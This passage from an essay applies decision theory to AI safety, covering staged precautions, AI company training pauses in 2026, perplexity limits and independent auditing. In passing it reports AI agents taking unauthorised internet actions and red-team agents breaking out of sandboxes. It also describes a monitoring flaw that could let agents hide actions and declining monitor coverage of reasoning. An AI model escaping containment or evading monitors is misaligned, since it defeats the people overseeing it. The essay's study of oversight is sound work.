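A payoff table has to list the possible states of the world, but sometimes nobody knows them all. Boyer-Kassem raises this objection to Peterson's proofs, which assume a list of outcomes. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in the 1930s, the gases seemed unusually safe because they didn't burn or poison people. Any table from that time would have left out the threat to the ozone layer, which scientists didn't discover until the 1970s. Stewart answers that the list can be provisional, and that precaution has no interesting application unless people specify at least some relevant outcomes. That seems right for choosing between options, but a provisional list doesn't protect against outcomes that nobody thought to include.

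None of the rules can handle outcomes that nobody has listed. Maximin can't find the worst outcome if it isn't in the table, and robust decision making tests policies only against futures that somebody has thought to program. *‘We simply do not know’* quotes John Maynard Keynes on how people usually cope with such uncertainty. They assume that the future will resemble the present, that current opinion and prices already reflect what is coming, or that the majority knows better. Keynes thought all three assumptions were liable to collapse. An investor who reasons that AI won't destroy humanity because earlier technologies didn't is relying on the first assumption.

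Because the table may omit some outcomes, there is reason to prefer options that reveal more about the situation. Inspectors who spend two months with a model may find a danger that nobody had imagined, which the company can then add to the table. Continuing also reveals more, but it may do so by causing the harm. Waiting brings losses too, and the American government's 2003 guidance on regulation acknowledged that these are hard to calculate, since the calculation requires the missing information.

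### If rivals continue

The table gives halting a payoff of 0 in the dangerous state on the assumption that the danger disappears when the company stops. If other companies are building similar models, one of them may cause the disaster instead. Some of Anthropic's staff gave this as their reason for continuing.

Suppose that when such models are dangerous, there is a 20% chance that a rival will cause the loss of 1,000, whether the company halts or slows down. In the dangerous state, halting then yields −200, and slowing down yields 80% of −60 plus 20% of −1,000, or −248. This makes the world much more dangerous but hardly changes the company's choice. Halting is still the maximin option, and it has the higher expected value when the probability that such models are dangerous is above 59%, compared with 53.8% originally.

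The result is very different if the company's choice affects what its rivals do. Suppose the chance of a rival's disaster is 20% after a halt but 10% after a slowdown, because the company's inspectors publish findings that other companies use.

| Payoff if such models are dangerous | Rivals' risk is 20% either way | Risk is 20% after a halt, 10% after a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −1,000 | −1,000 |
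| Slow down and inspect | −248 | −154 |
| Halt | −200 | −200 |

With the figures in the last column, halting is never the best option. Slowing down now has a better worst outcome and a better payoff if the models are safe, so it ranks above halting under maximin, minimax regret and expected value, whatever the probability of danger.

The same arithmetic could favour halting. If slower work by one company would make its rivals hurry, but a halt would persuade them to stop too, the risk might be 20% after a slowdown and 10% after a halt. The payoffs would then be −248 for slowing down and −100 for halting. For a government that could stop every company at once, the payoff for halting would be much closer to 0, though companies in other countries might carry on.

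An executive who says that stopping is pointless because rivals will go on has not said how much the company's own choice would change the danger from those rivals, which is the figure that matters most. The claim that a less careful company would take the lead needs evidence, just as the original warning does, and an executive who makes it usually has a financial reason to believe it.

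## Acting in steps while the system is opened to inspection

A company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous may be able to find out more. If it can, a precaution it can reverse next month is worth more than it seems today, because the company can decide whether to keep the precaution when it knows more.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision can't be reversed, a calculation that ignores what people will learn in the meantime undervalues waiting. For example, someone who builds on wild land can't restore it if it later proves more valuable than they thought, but someone who waits can still build. Arrow and Fisher called the value this calculation leaves out quasi-option value.

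### What a test is worth

In the payoff table from the previous section, continuing yields 100 if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Slowing down yields 70 or −60, and halting yields 0 either way. If the probability of danger is 10%, the expected payoff is −10 for continuing, 57 for slowing down and 0 for halting, so the company should slow down.

Suppose the company can first run a test that raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

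- The test raises an alarm 17% of the time. The probability of danger is then 47%, and slowing down is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 8.8.
- It finds nothing 83% of the time. The probability of danger is then 2.4%, and continuing is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 73.5.

value of the plan = 0.17 × 8.8 + 0.83 × 73.5 = 62.5

The test raises the value of the best plan from 57 to 62.5, so the company should pay up to 5.5 for it, including any loss from waiting for the result. That 5.5 is also the quasi-option value of holding back until the result arrives. A company that goes ahead at full speed before then loses this value, because it can't undo the harm if the test raises an alarm.

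When the chance of danger is 10%, the company would slow down even without the test, so an alarm doesn't change what it does. The test is useful only because a clean result can let the company speed up, and for that it must seldom miss a danger. If the hit rate were 70% instead of 80%, a clean result would leave a 3.6% chance of danger, which is too high to continue. The company would slow down whatever the test found, so the test would have no value.

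With the original 80% hit rate, the value of the test depends on how likely danger was to begin with:

| Probability of danger | Best choice without the test | Expected payoff without it | Expected payoff with it | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Continue | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0 |
| 1% | Continue | 89 | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| 5% | Slow down | 63.5 | 79.8 | 16.3 |
| 10% | Slow down | 57 | 62.5 | 5.5 |
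| 20% | Slow down | 44 | 48 | 4 |
| 50% | Slow down | 5 | 25.5 | 20.5 |
| 90% | Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company thinks the probability of danger is below about 0.4%, even an alarm wouldn't persuade it to slow down, and if it thinks the probability is above 84%, a clean result wouldn't persuade it to restart. The test is most valuable near the points where the company would change its mind. An executive who will release a model whatever the evaluators find is therefore wasting money on the evaluation, even if the evaluators are good.

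Waiting can also do permanent harm, to patients who miss a treatment or to a company that loses its lead. Quasi-option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves more options open, which is often but not always a short delay.

### Six steps, each with a way back

A staged response begins with precautions that take little effort and are easy to reverse, and goes further only as evidence arrives. An AI company could write down a plan like the one below before it receives a warning. The deadlines are illustrative.

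| Step | Who must act | Deadline | Go further if | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Head of security | 4 hours after the warning | Logs are missing or altered | The case is closed |
| Question the source | A safety officer outside the source's team | 2 days after the warning | The source gives something to test or compare | The warning contains only problems that engineers have already fixed |
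| Commission an independent check | A committee of the board | Start within 5 days, report within 21 | The model gets past a barrier, or the evaluator is refused access | A test with a known miss rate finds nothing |
| Restrict use | The manager in charge of the model | 24 hours after the finding | The problem recurs | The evaluator confirms the repair |
| Pause training | The chief executive, or the board if the chief executive refuses | 24 hours after the problem recurs | Two repairs fail | The model passes the test it failed |
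| Stop the project | The board, which also tells the regulator | 7 days after the second failed repair | | The board votes again on new evidence |

Preserving records comes first because companies routinely delete logs that investigators may need. It also takes almost no time or money, so even a warning at the bottom of Ansoff's scale, from someone who only senses a threat, justifies it. Questioning the source takes a few hours. The later steps take more time or money, and each depends on an investigator's findings, so the company doesn't have to decide on the day of the warning whether it believes a catastrophe is coming.

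The last column matters as much as the one before it, because managers who can't see how a precaution will end have a reason to resist starting it. If nobody is allowed to lift a precaution, the company will also accumulate restrictions from old false alarms.

The steps are for dangers that leave time to investigate. If a model is breaking into another company's computers, the engineer on duty should cut its connection before questioning anyone.

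### Planning the next step before it is needed

Water engineers have developed a more systematic way of planning in steps. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a long-term plan for managing water in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions in which each measure would no longer be good enough, such as the sea level at which a dyke is too low. They then estimate how soon those conditions could arrive under several scenarios and draw a map, like a metro map, of the measures that could follow one another. The plan consists of the first few actions, a list of later options to keep open, and the observations that will prompt a switch to another option.

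London's flood plan works in a similar way. The Thames Barrier has protected the city since 1982, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Environment Agency's 2012 plan, *Thames Estuary 2100*, began with maintenance and repairs and left the choice of a replacement for the barrier until later. It set aside land for future defences and listed ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of the walls. In 2023, after a review, the agency moved the date for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It expects to decide by 2040 what will protect London at the end of the century, because a new barrier may need to be working by about 2070.

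The thirty-year gap is there because large defences take so long to design, approve and build. The latest safe date for a decision is

date when the present measure fails − time needed to put the next one in place

A trigger that goes off only when the barrier is failing would come decades too late. AI companies that rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour face the same problem, and AISI has found that this is becoming harder to do. If a replacement would take a year to develop, work on it has to start at least a year before the present method stops working, so the trigger should be an early decline in the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch.

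Choosing the indicator is difficult even for rivers. Staff closed the Thames Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier winter, but 41 of those closures were to hold back the tide while heavy rain drained down the river. Someone who used closures to measure sea level might have wrongly concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected. The planners also have more than a century of tide-gauge records of the sea's slow rise, an advantage that AI companies lack.

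### A worry that buys a review

English hospitals already have a staged response to vague warnings, called Martha's Rule. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. Her parents had told staff at King's College Hospital in London that they were worried, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Her parents campaigned for the rule, which NHS England began introducing at 143 hospital sites in 2024 and extended to all acute hospitals in 2025.

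The rule has three parts. Staff ask patients or their families at least once a day whether the patient is getting better or worse. Any member of staff can ask a team from outside the ward to review a patient, at any hour. Patients and their relatives can ask for the same review. A worried caller doesn't need a diagnosis or an abnormal reading. Someone with experience of critical illness reviews the patient rapidly, and the reviewers decide about drugs, surgery or a bed in intensive care only after they have seen the patient.

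Between September 2024 and June 2025, NHS England counted 4,906 calls, of which 241, or about one in twenty, led to potentially life-saving interventions, such as a move to intensive care. It also counted 720 changes in care, such as a new antibiotic. If each call had triggered a transfer to intensive care, the hospitals would have moved roughly twenty patients for each one who needed such help. One in twenty is a good rate when each call triggers only a review. The calls did not overwhelm the reviewers, since sites averaged only three or four a month, although some were slow to start.

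These figures can't show how many people the rule has saved. Hospitals judge for themselves what was "potentially life-saving", and some of the patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later. Evidence on rapid review teams in general is less encouraging. In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such teams or carry on as before. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between the two groups. Staff often didn't call the team even when a patient met the criteria, which may explain part of the result. Martha's Rule addresses that problem by letting families call the team themselves, but nobody has tested it in a randomised trial.

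An AI company could adopt the same exchange. Any employee who raised a worry would be entitled to a review within days by people outside the project, but to nothing more until the reviewers had looked into it. Employees could then speak up without having to prove that a model was dangerous, and executives wouldn't need to fear that one nervous engineer could stop a training run.

### The pauses of 2026

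The companies' own precautions in 2026 went up and down the steps several times, though not according to one plan.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking ability |
| About 1 September, Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet |
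| September, OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January | No incident; to improve security and alignment |

When OpenAI paused training in August, it was following a rule it had set in advance. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence it acted on as preliminary, indicating that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have meant training the model further.

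After the Hugging Face breach, the company had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters. It then reviewed each project. Some resumed under new controls, and others stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Restoring the safest and most useful work early made it easier to keep the riskier work on hold.

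One of OpenAI's new rules is a good example of a precise trigger. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, three teams are alerted at once. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas the Challenger launch went ahead despite uncertainty the night before. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

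OpenAI's September pause had a clearer ending. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, engineers fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The exercise also helped outsiders by uncovering a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

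Anthropic was more reluctant to pause. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it too halted some training. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed.

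The November delay was different because it wasn't a response to an incident. It will last at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it won't use the model for research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

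Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated the effects of these measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are uncertain forecasts of unprecedented events, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor measure of its value, since two weeks in which evaluators examine a new model could be worth more than six in which nobody learns anything.

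The delay is also hard to read as a costly signal, because a company doesn't necessarily lose money when it delays a model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days earlier and that they rose on news of the delay. Investors may have seen a careful company as a safer investment, or the price may have risen for another reason.

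### Perplexity as a limit

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested how to measure progress towards such limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which companies would each adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

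Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 on one occasion and 1/8 on the next. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely answers. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a perplexity that the company promised not to go below.

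A number like this is a much clearer trigger than "too powerful", and companies can calculate it before a model has learned to use tools. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the number a good candidate for one measure to use as a trigger and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures anyway.

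Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning happens after perplexity is measured, so a company could obey the limit and still build a far more capable model.

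In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies would also put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

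The disagreement is therefore about which measures should set the limits, not whether to have limits. Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but they don't rule it out as one of several triggers. A company could agree to stop and test when either perplexity or success at hacking passed a fixed level. Companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units, since a model can look better because the text is easier.

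### What outsiders could inspect

A staged response depends on someone being able to inspect the system. In August, readers of OpenAI's announcement could see what the company said it had done but not whether it had worked. The Chinese business site Yicai collected their doubts in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Some commenters asked what evidence would show users that a model had met the new standard. Others suspected that "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, because outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

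By late autumn a few outsiders could see more of OpenAI's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach, also carried out a pilot review of those systems and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the repairs. Outsiders could therefore have some confidence that the weaknesses had existed, but less confidence that they had been repaired.

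According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have roughly the same access as employees. They could examine failed tests and question the engineers who ran them, which would answer many of the questions the November warning left open. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports stronger public bodies that test models before release. But a company can narrow access that it grants voluntarily. Amodei wants the law to require such access and to let the government block training or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable.

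The Carnegie Endowment's November report on California's law, which Scott Singer led and Ziosi and eleven others helped to write, explains why access matters. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law addresses this by trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, so the state is currently better set up to trust companies than to verify what they claim.

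The list of contributors shows how few people can do this work. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't make their conclusions wrong, and the state office needs such people. But a government that wants evaluators with no ties to the companies will have few to choose from.

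### How the steps fail

A trigger can be so vague that nobody can tell whether it has been met. In August, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", without saying what evidence or how much. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may be sincere, but he doesn't say what observation would change the company's mind. A better commitment would list two or three test results that would stop training unless the embedded evaluators agreed that it could continue.

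Companies can also move a trigger as they approach it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026. OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework just as a model reached the top threshold. OpenAI describes the change as a tightening, and a company that learns something new should be able to improve its rules. But letting a company change its own rules is risky, because it benefits from relaxing them. A company could make stricter triggers take effect at once and looser ones only after six months and an outside review, so that it would gain nothing by loosening a trigger in the week a model reached it.

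Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Outside reviewers are only a partial answer if they depend on the companies they review. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when pollution was actually higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

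An evaluator of AI models who hopes to be invited back is in a similar position to the original auditors. A government could collect a fee from every large developer, assign evaluators at random from an approved list, and have another team repeat some of their tests. In Gujarat, any trained person could measure the smoke. This would be harder with AI because few evaluators have the necessary skills and each company's systems are different.

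Some harms happen before any committee can act. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acted once a second could take 3,600 actions in that hour. For these harms, the barrier has to be in place already, or an automatic system has to cut the connection without waiting for anyone. A slow response may still prevent the next accident, but it can't be the main defence against something that happens only once.

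The last weakness is a pause without an exit test. Anthropic's November delay has an earliest end date, but that date will arrive whether or not the security work succeeds. A condition such as "until the model is safe" may never be met, and commercial pressure will eventually override it. OpenAI's September pause came closest to a workable test, since agents attacked the new defences before training resumed. It would have been more convincing if outsiders had chosen the attacks and checked the repairs. A good exit test also includes a plan for failure, so that a company that misses a deadline doesn't have to invent the next step.

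### Keeping score

However a company responds to a warning, it can keep a record to help people weigh the next one. The record should include the date, the exact claim, what the person giving the warning had seen, how likely they thought the claim was to be true, and when someone will check the outcome. An investigator should write the record before the check begins, because memories change once people know the answer.

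A successful precaution can make a true warning look false. If an engineer warns that a sandbox has a hole and a colleague closes it the next day, there will be no break-out, but the warning should still count as correct because the hole was there. It is therefore better to record whether investigators found the problem than whether it caused harm. Claims that nobody has managed to check should be recorded as unresolved, not as false alarms.

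A register of warnings isn't enough to calculate a hit rate, because it leaves out the dangers nobody flagged. The company also has to examine a random sample of the cases that drew no warning. Suppose it ran 1,000 tests in a year and staff raised concerns about 30 of them, 12 of which had a real weakness. It then examines a random 100 of the other 970 and finds one more weakness, which suggests there were about 10 among those 970.

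| | Real weakness | No weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 12 | 18 |
| Nobody warned | about 10 | about 960 |

The hit rate is about 55%, the false alarm rate 1.8%, and the likelihood ratio about 30. The ratio is still rough, since it would have been about 16 if the sample had turned up three weaknesses instead of one. But the estimate would be based on the company's own staff and systems, and no longer on Flemish doctors or nurses in Minnesota.

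The company should keep separate scores for different kinds of claim, because someone who is good at spotting weak sandboxes may be poor at predicting what a model will do with its freedom. It shouldn't use the scores to reward or punish individuals, or people will stop reporting anything they aren't sure of. It should also let outside evaluators see the whole register, including warnings of dangers that never materialized.
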